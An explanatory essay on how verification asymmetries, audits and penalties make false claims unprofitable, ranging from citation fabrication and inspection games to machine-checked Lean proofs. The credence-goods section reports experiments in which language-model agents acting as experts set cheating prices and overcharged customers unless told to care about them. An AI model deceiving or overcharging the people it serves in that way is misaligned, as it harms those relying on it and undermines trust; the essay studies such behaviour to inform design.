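# Verification asymmetries that make false claims costlier to sustain than to refute

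## What it means for a lie to be possible but unprofitable

A refutation asymmetry exists when a false claim is harder for the party making it to keep up than for an opponent to expose. Mathematicians create one by demanding proofs, and cryptographers by making people commit to an answer in advance. Courts try to create one with cross-examination, which is less dependable. Whoever runs such an arrangement doesn't have to believe that the speaker is honest, or even be able to tell, as long as somebody can easily expose a lie.

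Irving, Christiano and Amodei brought the idea into AI safety in *AI safety via debate* (2018), where they proposed that two AI systems argue against each other before a human. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They left it to experiments to determine whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

A person can be able to deceive without gaining by it. The ability depends on the speaker's fluency, knowledge of the audience and memory of what they have already said. Whether a lie is profitable also depends on what being believed is worth, how much money or effort the false version takes to produce, who is likely to check and what follows if they find something. A cashier who is quick at arithmetic and can keep a straight face can skim from an open cash box. If the shop installs a till that prints a numbered record of every sale,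 and the owner counts the drawer each night, skimming is no longer profitable, even though the cashier is as skilled as before.

Suppose a speaker can lie so well that listeners cannot detect a false claim from the words or the delivery. The speaker then gains as much from a false claim as from a true one, as long as listeners believe both. If the true claim takes a week's work and the false one takes a minute, the speaker does better by lying. Conscience might prevent this, but listeners cannot observe it and so should not rely on it. The remaining option is to make lying less rewarding, which is possible even against a perfect deceiver because some checks do not depend on the listener's impression of the speaker. For example, a listener can multiply 73 by 107 and find that the product is not 8,051, however convincing the speaker was.

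### Three costs, in arithmetic and in medicine

A few terms make the cases easier to compare. The claimant is the person or AI system that asserts something and gains if others believe it. The challenger looks for flaws in the claim and earns a reward for finding one. The judge decides whether the claim stands, but has limited time or skill. Computer scientists who study proof systems call the claimant the prover and the judge the verifier. One person can fill two of these roles. For example, a reader who looks up a suspicious reference and then stops trusting the paper is both challenger and judge.

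How the parties fare depends on how much effort it takes to produce a true claim with its support, to produce and sustain a false one, and to refute the false one. Stating a falsehood takes almost no effort on nearly any subject, but how hard it is to sustain once someone challenges it varies by subject.

Suppose a claimant earns a fee for splitting 8,051 into two smaller whole numbers. An honest claimant who tries the primes in order reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt and reports 83 × 97. For a 600-digit number chosen to be hard, no publicly known method can do the same job on ordinary computers. A dishonest claimant can skip the search and report 73 × 107 for 8,051, but a challenger who multiplies gets 7,811. Refuting the lie takes less work than finding the honest answer, and no further argument can sustain it against anyone who multiplies.

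A false medical diagnosis takes little effort to sustain, and refuting it can take more work than making an honest one. Suppose a doctor or an AI system tells a tired patient, without evidence, that an early autoimmune disease explains the fatigue. Supporting that claim properly would take a history, an examination, blood tests and perhaps months of observation, but making it up takes one sentence. When the first test comes back negative, the claimant can simply add that tests often miss early disease. The challenger has to arrange a second examination and more tests, may have to wait as long as an honest doctor would have, and may end up with only a probability when the patient wanted a definite answer.

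In the arithmetic case, the two factors serve as a certificate, an object supplied with a claim that lets the judge check it without redoing the work. Proving a large number prime takes a great deal of computation, yet, as *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) explains, the prover can leave behind a certificate of primality that others verify quickly. The same essay mentions convex optimisation, a family of problems about finding the best value under constraints. Finding the solution may take a powerful machine, but a phone may be enough to confirm that nothing better exists. Claims that no solution exists tend to be harder to check, since there is no solution to present. Medicine also has certificates of a sort. A diagnosis based on a tissue sample is much easier to contest than some others because a second pathologist can examine the sample under a microscope. How easily a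 claim can be checked therefore depends on the particular claim, and not simply on whether it belongs to mathematics or medicine.

A judge is sound if they never accept a false claim, or do so only with a small stated probability. A judge is complete if an honest claimant can get them to accept a true claim. Neither property is useful alone, since a judge who rejects everything is perfectly sound. Multiplying out a claimed factorisation achieves both without error, while spot checks leave some probability of accepting a false claim. If 4 of a paper's 40 references are invented and the judge looks up 5 at random, the paper gets through about 57 times in 100. With 20 lookups, it gets through about 5 times in 100, solely because the judge checked more references.

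### Checking an answer and finding it

A better-known comparison is between the work of checking an answer and the work of finding it. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI systems, gives the example of Sudoku, where filling the grid takes many attempts but checking a filled grid takes almost no work. By contrast, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. People can also widen the gap by preparing. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a thorough set of test cases spares a reader from going through a program line by line.

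Comparing how hard an answer is to check with how hard it is to find leaves out whether anyone would gain by lying, and it assumes that somebody runs the check. A lie can be unprofitable even when checking is no easier than solving. For example, someone who gives a false sum of two 900-digit numbers gains nothing if a challenger is sure to add them. Lying can still be profitable when an answer is trivially easy to check but nobody checks it.

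Scientific references show the second case on a large scale. A title search usually settles whether a cited paper exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matched 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against bibliographic databases. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only the excess over the level before language models came into wide use. They estimated that there were 146,932 references to nonexistent works in 2025, in four collections that hold a fraction of the literature. A separate *Lancet* study of biomedical papers, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found an invented reference in one in 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

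Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, pass its moderation, which is not designed to audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

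These invented references are mostly unchecked machine errors rather than lies, but they do measure what a liar could have got away with. The researchers responsible do not seem to have suffered for them. On arXiv, their output from before 2023 to 2025 grew 1.93 times as much as that of matched colleagues. However, the language models that invent references also speed up writing, so this growth is not proof that the inventions themselves helped. More worrying for anyone who relies on quick lookups, invented titles now appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a search for a paper that never existed can return a hit. False references have become harder to refute without any effort from a liar, because earlier ones went unchallenged.

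arXiv has responded by going after the payoff. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors now risk a year's suspension if a submission contains incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, such as an invented reference or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. After the year is up, arXiv may accept only work that has already passed peer review, typically for three submissions. The rule leaves everyone as able to fake a bibliography as before. It usually holds all consenting co-authors responsible, though, which gives each of them a reason to look at the reference list, and so adds challengers as well as a penalty. Detection is the weak point. The research-integrity specialists in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban and doubted that anyone could police it at scale.

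### When falsehoods are cheap and refutations dear

References are easy to refute for anyone who tries, but a great many other claims are hard to refute. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini proposed what is now known as Brandolini's law, which says that refuting bullshit takes about ten times the energy needed to produce it. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada who covers disinformation, estimated that he had spent three days checking a pandemic video that took its maker 15 minutes, a ratio of nearly a hundred to one if each day was eight hours. Some claims take even longer to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of someone recommending a diet of only bison and broccoli. The advice takes seconds to invent, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

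The adage was more a joke about television politics than a measurement, but *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since measured what it costs to write and check false articles. The study had seven language models write false or misleading news articles, then gave them to an AI agent with web search to fact-check. An article cost 1.45 US cents on average to write and 17.86 cents to check, 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on the model that wrote the article, and nearly all of that variation came from the cost of writing. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents for every model's articles, while writing cost from about an eighth of a cent to over 4 cents. Using a cheaper model to write therefore raises the ratio even if its lies are no better.

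The cost of checking is estimated from search fees and the length of the agent's transcripts. It covers an attempt, which may not reach a verdict if the evidence is not on the public web. The 1.45 cents covers only producing a falsehood, not sustaining it, because nobody cross-questioned the articles' writers. Requiring claimants to answer questions about details would add to the cost of lying.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that AI is pushing science as a whole towards the reverse case. A plausible paper used to require expertise, data and months of labour, which served as a rough, unintended filter because people with nothing to report seldom went to the trouble. AI has made papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. Ma calls the result "epistemic pollution", a build-up of papers,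 surveys and peer reviews that look sound but are unreliable. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to produce. On this account, reviewers can be as diligent as ever and still fall behind, because they relied on papers being hard to write relative to the effort of checking them.

Ma doubts that better AI will fix this by making fewer errors and catching more. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems as long as journals and employers reward plausibility. Ma adds that a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, whereas a better checker still has to go through them one at a time. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because generators also write papers one at a time, and what matters is how much work checking a paper takes compared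 with generating it. Ma's evidence that automated checking is poor also comes partly from 2025 benchmarks, and models have improved a good deal since. The stronger point is that an author writes an argument down once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to extract the claims, evidence and unstated assumptions from the prose again.

Readers could share the work of checking claims if they trusted a common check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing that several language models found the facts accurate and the logic consistent, much as mathematicians already run AI-written proofs through a proof checker and programmers run AI-written code through tests. If this worked, false claims would be easier to refute. But a language model gives an opinion rather than applying fixed rules to every step as a proof checker does, and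 an author can keep rewording a false passage until that opinion is favourable.

Ma proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" beside the paper, a diagram that records each claim, assumption and piece of evidence separately and shows which support which. The author does the work of laying out the argument, so reviewers can inspect one link without reconstructing the rest. No one has tested whether this saves reviewers time, and Ma concedes that a cheat can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose. But the cheat would have put each supporting link in writing, and a challenger could pick one and ask to see the evidence behind it.

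## Working out whether a lie would pay

A designer can calculate whether the risk of a challenge is enough to deter a cheat. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a false claim, G the claimant's gain if others believe it, L the loss if someone exposes it, c the extra cost of building and defending it, and H the payoff of honesty. Lying pays only if

(1 − p)G − pL − c > H

The left-hand side is the average return on a lie. The claimant gains G if the lie survives, loses L if it doesn't, and spends c either way. A designer wants the inequality to fail for every claimant who might be tempted to lie.

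Take a consultancy that can earn 100 for a report with an invented finding, or 40 for an honest one. Inventing the finding and answering questions about it costs an extra 5. The client checks 20% of reports and each check catches 90% of lies, so p is 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18. If exposure costs the consultancy nothing beyond its fee, the lie returns 82 − 5 = 77 on average, nearly twice what honesty pays. The loss at which lying stops paying is

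L = ((1 − p)G − c − H) / p = (82 − 5 − 40) / 0.18 ≈ 206

The penalty has to be about twice the gain because the consultancy would pay it less than one time in five. The loss needed changes a good deal with the amount of checking, and with what honesty pays:

| Share of reports checked | Chance of exposure | Loss needed if honesty pays 40 | Loss needed if honesty pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 511 | 956 |
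| 20% | 0.18 | 206 | 428 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 53 | 164 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 2 | 76 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0 | 6 |

The right-hand column describes a consultancy that has found nothing and has no honest report to sell. Deterring it from lying takes a larger penalty at every level of checking, so a penalty set for the typical claimant will not deter those with the strongest reason to lie. Paying something for an honest "we found nothing" reduces the penalty needed.

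Repeated checks raise p, the chance of detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit has a 32% chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 69% chance. The book recommends better detection and better-aimed inspections over hiring more auditors. Repetition also raises the risk for habitual liars. If each lie has an 18% chance of being exposed, someone who tells ten has an 86% chance that at least one comes to light, which matters a great deal if one exposure discredits the rest.

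These figures hold only if each check succeeds or fails independently of the others. In practice, the 10% of lies that a check misses may all be of one kind, and a claimant who discovers which kind will tell only those. For that claimant, p is close to zero, however often anyone checks. A designer should therefore measure the catch rate on lies made to evade the check, because an average over ordinary mistakes will be too high.

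The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recounts Gary Becker's 1968 argument that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the probability of detection and the severity of the punishment. Severe punishment can then make up for rare detection. Since inspections cost money and threats cost very little, it is tempting to check almost nobody and impose enormous punishments on the few who get caught.

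### How far a penalty can replace checking

In *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, Ertemel (2026) calculates how the audit rate needed to keep claims honest depends on the sanction for lying, when people claim shares of a fund too small to pay everyone. If an audit always reveals the truth, the lowest rate that deters an exaggerated claim is the gain from exaggerating divided by the sum of that gain and the sanction. A sanction equal to the gain requires auditing half the claims, and a sanction nine times the gain requires auditing a tenth. As the sanction grows without limit, the required audit rate falls towards zero.

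Sanctions are limited in practice because people can lose only what they have and courts restrict what an institution may take. Checks are also sometimes wrong, and when penalties are rare and ruinous, a false positive ruins an honest person. Ertemel therefore treats the sanction as something institutions fix or cap, and asks how much auditing is needed given that limit.

The audit rate can also fall short when several people lie at once. In Ertemel's example, two claimants are each owed 1 from a fund of 4, each can claim 3 instead, and the fine is 1. If both exaggerate and neither is audited, they get 2 each. Auditing each of them with an independent probability of one half still leaves an incentive to lie, because catching one liar frees money for the other, who then collects 3 if not audited. Exaggerating yields 1.25 on average, against 1 for honesty. If the authority instead tosses a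 single coin to decide whether to audit both or neither, exaggerating yields 1 on average, the same as honesty, so the incentive disappears.

Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, look at what happens when penalties are small. Students sit an exam at home and report their own marks, and the teacher can retest some of them under supervision. If a caught cheat's mark only drops to zero, the teacher has to retest everyone to get every grade exactly right. The teacher can do less retesting by giving all students at least 60 out of 100. A student who reports 90 then needs a retest only one time in three, because a cheat would average 60 by lying and can get 60 without lying. If the teacher can instead give a mark as low as minus 100, no guaranteed mark is needed, and retesting 47% of reports of 90 is enough.

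The guaranteed 60 raises H, but it gives weak students marks they haven't earned. Meir and colleagues consider schemes that make honesty each student's best choice and never mark an honest student down. They prove that, when retests are perfectly accurate, no such scheme improves on this family in both accuracy and the number of retests. When retests are noisy, the schemes they offer are good but not necessarily the best.

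Designers can also raise c by demanding more evidence, which makes lies more expensive to build, but honest claimants have to meet the same demand. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) models creditors who pay to support the true part of a claim and pay at least as much, per unit, to support any false part. Creditors tell the truth only if proving a true unit never costs more than it brings in and supporting a false unit never costs less than it brings in. Under the usual rule of paying everyone in proportion to their claims, no positive cost of honest proof satisfies this in all cases. Some honest creditors would claim less than they are owed because proving the rest isn't worth the expense. An evidence requirement that stops liars can therefore fail on completeness because it makes some true claims too expensive to prove.

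### The checker's own incentive

The payoff inequality takes the checking rate as given, but that rate depends on whether checking is worth the checker's while. Suppose a checker pays k for each check and gains B for each lie caught. If a share x of claims are false and a check never misses, the average check earns xB − k, so checking is profitable only when x is above k/B. With a cost of 2 and a reward of 50, the checker breaks even when 4% of claims are false. If lying becomes rarer than that, a checker who cares about the money stops checking, and lying becomes profitable again.

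Economists call this an inspection game. Neither side can settle on a fixed course, because constant lying would prompt checks, and constant checking would deter the lies that make checks worthwhile. In equilibrium, claimants lie at the rate k/B, and the checker checks just often enough to leave them indifferent between lying and telling the truth. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the game's famous paradox, that a bigger penalty leaves the rate of lying unchanged. If the client in the earlier example doubles the consultancy's loss from 206 to 412, the checking rate that keeps the consultancy indifferent drops from 20% to about 12%. A checker who is free to choose will therefore check less often, and the consultancy will lie as often as before.

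Halving the checking cost k or doubling B halves the rate of lying, but neither brings it to zero. The rate rises when checking has unpleasant consequences for the checker. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, the checker also incurs a loss for auditing an honest claimant. If that loss is 10 in the example above, the break-even rate of lying rises from 4% to 20%. A reviewer who loses friends over unfounded queries is in this position, and will tolerate a good deal of dishonesty before asking.

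Real populations may not settle at the equilibrium. When Ishikawa and Fontanari let large populations adapt by copying whoever is doing better, lying and inspection rise and fall around it in endless cycles. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates either lying or honesty, and the size of the penalty has some influence on which. Lying tends to die out when penalties are very high or barely exceed the gain from lying, and does so least often when they are in between. This is weak support for severe penalties, because people in the model only copy one another, so nobody can start lying again once the last liar has reformed. When inspectors are very scarce, the size of the penalty stops mattering in their model too.

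A designer can avoid the problem by binding the checker to a fixed rate of audits, for instance by drawing claims at random and paying for each check completed instead of each lie found. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people gaming a scoring system. In its model, if the auditor commits to a rate that people can see, they stop gaming once the expected penalty reaches the gain. Without that commitment, the inspection game returns. If the audits are hidden, people respond to the rate they believe in, which they underestimate in this model, so publishing the rate deters more lying with the same number of audits. A designer can also plant false claims among the real ones. If planted lies make up at least k/B of all claims, looking for lies remains worthwhile even when every real claimant is honest.

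Binding also matters in lending, where economists first worked out a theory of costly state verification, in which only one party knows the facts and the other must pay to see them. Zumer and colleagues trace it to Robert Townsend's 1979 study of loans of this kind. The standard solution is ordinary debt. Suppose the borrower owes 100. If the borrower pays in full, the lender has no reason to look at the books. If the borrower claims that the business made only 60, the lender pays for an inspection and takes whatever is there. A borrower who made 150 therefore gains nothing by claiming 60, and the lender pays to check only the reports that a liar would want to make.

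Debt works here only if the lender actually inspects. When borrowers know that every report of hardship will bring an inspection, they report hardship only when it is true, so each inspection only confirms what the lender could have assumed. A lender who reconsiders at that point will skip the inspection to save the fee, and borrowers who foresee this will start to lie. A contract or regulation that compels the inspection is therefore worth having, even though inspectors will almost never find a false report if it works.

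Agarwal and colleagues try a different remedy for AI systems: they keep changing the rewards so that the checker always has an incentive to look for errors. They trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. One wrote programs or declined to, and the other tried to write a test that the program would fail. With adaptive rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% of samples to 29%, while they stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. The team trained each version only once. On a separate set of programming problems, the model again gave fewer wrong answers. This was partly because it declined more often, which also meant that it solved fewer problems overall than a version trained with fixed rewards.

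### Evidence that cannot be forged

A claimant who cannot forge evidence may still be able to withhold it. For example, a seller with a laboratory certificate stating a product's true quality can choose whether to show it. Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed why almost all such sellers can be expected to disclose what they have.

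In a simple example, product quality runs from 1 to 5, each level is equally common, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If buyers assumed that uncertified products were average, they would pay 3 for them, and sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their certificates. The remaining uncertified products would then be worth 2 on average, so sellers with a 3 would disclose too. That would leave products of quality 1 and 2, worth 1.5 on average, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Only the worst products would remain uncertified, so buyers should pay 1 for anything without a certificate. Economists call this process unravelling. Every seller whose product is better than the worst loses money by staying quiet, so sellers disclose even without the threat of a fine.

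Unravelling happens only if buyers know that the seller has a certificate. If half of all sellers never had one, for reasons unrelated to quality, some sellers are silent simply because they have nothing to show. Buyers should then pay about 2.57 for a product offered without a certificate, and sellers with certificates for quality 1 or 2 can hide among those who have none. Disclosure must also be cheap, or sellers with middling products will not disclose. A designer who wants silence to count as an admission should therefore require every claimant to obtain the evidence, and should make it cheap to show.

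It also needs sceptical buyers, and laboratory subjects have not been sceptical enough. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin showed one player, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5, which the sender could either reveal truthfully or withhold. The other player then guessed the number. Guessers earned more for accuracy, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts, but many guessers overestimated the hidden numbers, so senders gained by hiding more than they should in theory. Guessers improved when they saw the true number after every round. Most judges outside a laboratory don't get that feedback, because a claimant who has successfully withheld something rarely reveals it to them later.

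A system's designer can instead build the scepticism into the rules. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one GPT-4.1 agent propose trades and another approve or reject them, under a rule that borderline proposals without checkable claims should normally fail. All the borderline proposals were in fact acceptable. The approving agent accepted at most about 9% of them when the trader submitted only the trade, and over 96% when the trader added a few structured claims about its purpose and risk. Because the rule required the rejections, they aren't evidence that language models draw the right inference when a claimant offers no support. The experiment shows that a firm rule can lead to the rejection of nearly all honest proposals when claimants have no way to supply evidence.

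Bańka and Chudziak also offer the experiment as a test of deterrence, using a payoff inequality much like the one above. (Their final condition has the two cost terms the wrong way round, which would make a lie harder to deter as its cost rises.) The experiment is weak evidence about deterrence because fewer than 1% of approved trades broke the limits both with frequent audits and with none, so the audits had little to deter.

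Milgrom and John Roberts considered judges who are not sceptical in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A sophisticated judge who knows what the claimant wants can learn everything from one interested party by assuming the worst about anything that party leaves out. A naive judge generally needs several parties with competing interests, so that one has a reason to bring up whatever another would like to leave out. They found that even this competition is not always enough. Still, a designer has a reason to pay for a challenger when training every judge to be suspicious isn't practical.

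### When seeing the work did not restore trade

In some markets, buyers have evidence of what a seller did but not of whether it was needed. A driver can watch a mechanic replace a gearbox and still not know whether the old one was broken. Economists call such services credence goods. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested whether language models could trade them.

Each market had four experts and four customers, all copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each customer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. Customers who were treated paid the expert's price and gained 10 if the treatment worked. Those who stayed away got 1.6. In one version, experts could do and charge what they liked. Under "verifiability",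 customers could see which treatment they received, so experts had to charge for the one they had performed. Under "liability", experts had to fix the problem.

In theory, verifiability should be enough. An expert who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 on either, so gains nothing from a false diagnosis. Customers should recognise this and choose that expert over any whose prices reward cheating. In the payoff inequality, these prices remove the difference between G and H without raising p or L.

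The market still collapsed under verifiability. No customer approached an expert, just as in the unregulated version, whereas every customer did under liability. Most experts under verifiability had set prices that made the cheap treatment more profitable, and they charged too much for it. At prices of 4 and 7, for example, an expert earns 2 from each cheap treatment and 1 from each expensive one, and so does best by giving everyone the cheap one. A customer who works this out expects to gain only 1 and stays at home. Some experts, who had been told to maximise everyone's total payoff, set prices that removed this incentive. Customers avoided them too, although these experts would have treated them honestly.

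People were better at trusting each other. When Erlei ran the market with human experts and customers, about 65% of customers took part when there were no rules, and verifiability made no difference. Liability raised participation to about 80%. Most of the human experts were honest even when cheating would have paid, so customers were often right to ignore the experts' incentives.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the exercise with a later model, GPT-5.1. Single encounters mostly failed again unless experts were liable or were instructed to maximise the total payoff. Over 16 rounds, falling prices drew most customers back, but experts kept cheating them unless instructed to care about the customer. Counting transactions would therefore have wrongly suggested that trust had returned. Markets with verifiability again did no better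 than unregulated ones, and letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds had only small and inconsistent effects on honesty.

Both models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may set prices more sensibly. But customers under verifiability would still see only the treatment, while the lie was in the diagnosis. Their only protection against that lie was an inference from prices, which neither side handled well. Liability worked because experts could no longer leave a problem unfixed, but most of them still dishonestly charged the high price for small problems. The experimental software also enforced liability perfectly, whereas a real patient or driver has to prove that the expert failed them.

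### Where the inequality gives no protection

The payoff inequality assumes that exposure cancels the gain. Often the claimant has already collected it, as when a seller withdraws the buyer's payment months before anyone inspects the goods. Lying then pays if G − pL − c > H, so the penalty needed rises by G, from 206 to 306 in the consultancy example. The seller may also have spent the money or left the country by then, so there may be little left to take. Holding payment back until the time for challenges has passed restores the original condition, and deposits in disputes over computation serve the same purpose.

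A penalty also fails if the claimant doesn't mind it. Fines mean little to a firm that is already insolvent, and a ban means little to someone with a disposable account. A language model has no money to lose, and a penalty affects it only to the extent that training has made its behaviour respond to one. With L at zero, only exposure itself can deter. The consultancy would then lie unless the chance of exposure reached 55%, which requires checking 61% of its reports if checks catch 90% of lies. If a claimant also earns nothing by honesty and can fabricate for free, only certain exposure is enough to deter it.

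Many arrangements have no formal penalty and rely on the claimant wanting to be believed next time, so L is the value of future trust. That value disappears if everyone knows when the relationship will end. Erlei and Meub give the standard argument for their 16-round market. In the final round, an expert has no reputation left to protect and will cheat. Customers expect this whatever happens in round 15, so the expert gains nothing by being honest in that round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

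Even when the working relationship has no known end, one lie can be worth more than all the future work it puts at risk. Suppose the consultancy expects 20 more honest jobs at 40 each, so that exposure would cost it 800 in lost work. That is enough to deter a lie worth 100, even if only 20% of reports are checked. If a client offers 10,000 for a favourable finding, however, lying is profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds 92%. The check catches only 90% of lies, so the consultancy would expect to profit from lying even if the client checked every report.

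## Requiring a proof that a machine can check

A check that misses one lie in ten cannot deter a claimant who stands to gain 10,000. In mathematics, a judge can apply a much stricter test by accepting a claim only if it comes with a proof that a computer can check step by step. If the checking program has no errors, no proof of a false statement will pass, however much the claimant would pay for one. As long as somebody runs the check, the chance of exposure (p in the payoff inequality) is 1, so a lie earns nothing even without a penalty.

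In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and ended up 99% sure it was correct. Hales then had a machine check the proof, a project that took from 2003 to 2014. Most results get far less scrutiny. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally verify everything they rely on.

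Hales needed eleven years partly because a proof for a machine has to spell out steps that a human reader would fill in. Until recently, a judge who insisted on such proofs would have rejected most true theorems, which is a failure of completeness. AI has greatly reduced the work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, holds a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by rewriting its known proof in a language that a checker can read. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's Claude formalised it in eleven days, using 13 million lines of code. Buzzard compiled the code himself.

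### From a claim to a checked proof

The software for this is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs and which checks that each proof is valid. Mathematicians and AI companies now mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013. Someone first has to write the claim in Lean's language, and then the claimant supplies the proof. Here is a very small example:

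```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the claim that, for any statements p and q, if h is a proof of "p and q", then "q and p" is true. The second line is the proof, which swaps the two halves of h.

Lean's kernel, a small program that applies a fixed set of logical rules, accepts or rejects this proof. It starts from h, which proves "p and q", so h.right proves q and h.left proves p. By one of its rules, a proof of one statement followed by a proof of another makes a proof of both, in that order, so the pair on the second line proves "q and p". The kernel checks that this matches the claim and accepts the theorem. If the claimant had written ⟨h.left, h.right⟩ instead, the kernel would have rejected it, because that puts a proof of p where a proof of q is needed.

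Nobody writes a long proof in this much detail. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves nearly the same theorem in several ways, including with the single word "grind", a command that makes Lean search for a proof. A large part of Lean called the elaborator turns what the author typed into a complete proof in the kernel's minimal language. The elaborator and the search commands can contain mistakes without letting a false theorem pass, because the kernel checks what they produce.

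A proof can pass the kernel and still depend on something its author merely assumed. Lean lets anyone declare an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, so a claimant could declare a famous conjecture as an axiom and "prove" it in one step. Authors can also write "sorry", a placeholder for an unfinished step. To catch both, the judge has Lean list every axiom the theorem depends on. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that Mathlib, Lean's large shared mathematics library, uses only three. Roughly, they allow a proof to treat equivalent statements as equal, to pick an element from any non-empty collection, and to merge objects that count as equivalent. The claimant should have to explain any other axiom on the list.

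Trail of Bits' spoof *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how useful the list of axioms is. In it, Lean appears to accept a proof of Fermat's theorem that is only a few lines long. The security firm had been reviewing code with GPT-5.6 and found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. That disagreement yields a contradiction, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The proof used a shortcut that hands part of the checking to the compiler, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean recorded the shortcut as a fourth axiom, which anyone who printed the list would have seen. Lean's developers merged a first repair about three hours after the report and finished the job five days later.

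Since the kernel is also software and could have bugs, a careful judge also exports the proof and runs it through checkers written by other people. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) presents this as a basic feature of the system. Finally, someone compares the formal claim with the intended one, which no kernel can do.

The judge does not have to trust the proof's author, because the kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a Fields medallist, a fraud or a language model. The author's confidence and fluency do not affect the result. Repeated attempts do not help a false claim either. If a referee passed 1% of false proofs at random, a claimant who submitted 100 different ones would have a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A sound kernel would reject all 100. The language-model reviews that Cunningham predicts do not offer this guarantee.

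The people running the check don't need to understand the proof either. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his about which he still had "some small lingering doubts". A team led by Johan Commelin confirmed it with minor corrections and simplified it. According to slides from Lean (2026), the project behind the software, the team did this without fully understanding the proof.

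### A proof too long for any referee

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that the zeta function is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed.

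Alpöge published a proof too long for a person to read. He posted a four-page note with 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish. He also could not have guided a referee through the argument. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". He said that the Lean code should settle any doubt.

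Journals don't usually get far in reviewing a submission whose author says this. Yet a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Volunteers had put it through four tests that Buzzard had published the week before. The tests check whether the claim is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that claim, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

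Mathlib already contained a correct formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge had not written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported it more than a year earlier, so specialists in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording before anyone had a proof to promote. The volunteers made a file that contained only this statement and drew only on Mathlib. Two separate tools, one of them called comparator, confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was the same.

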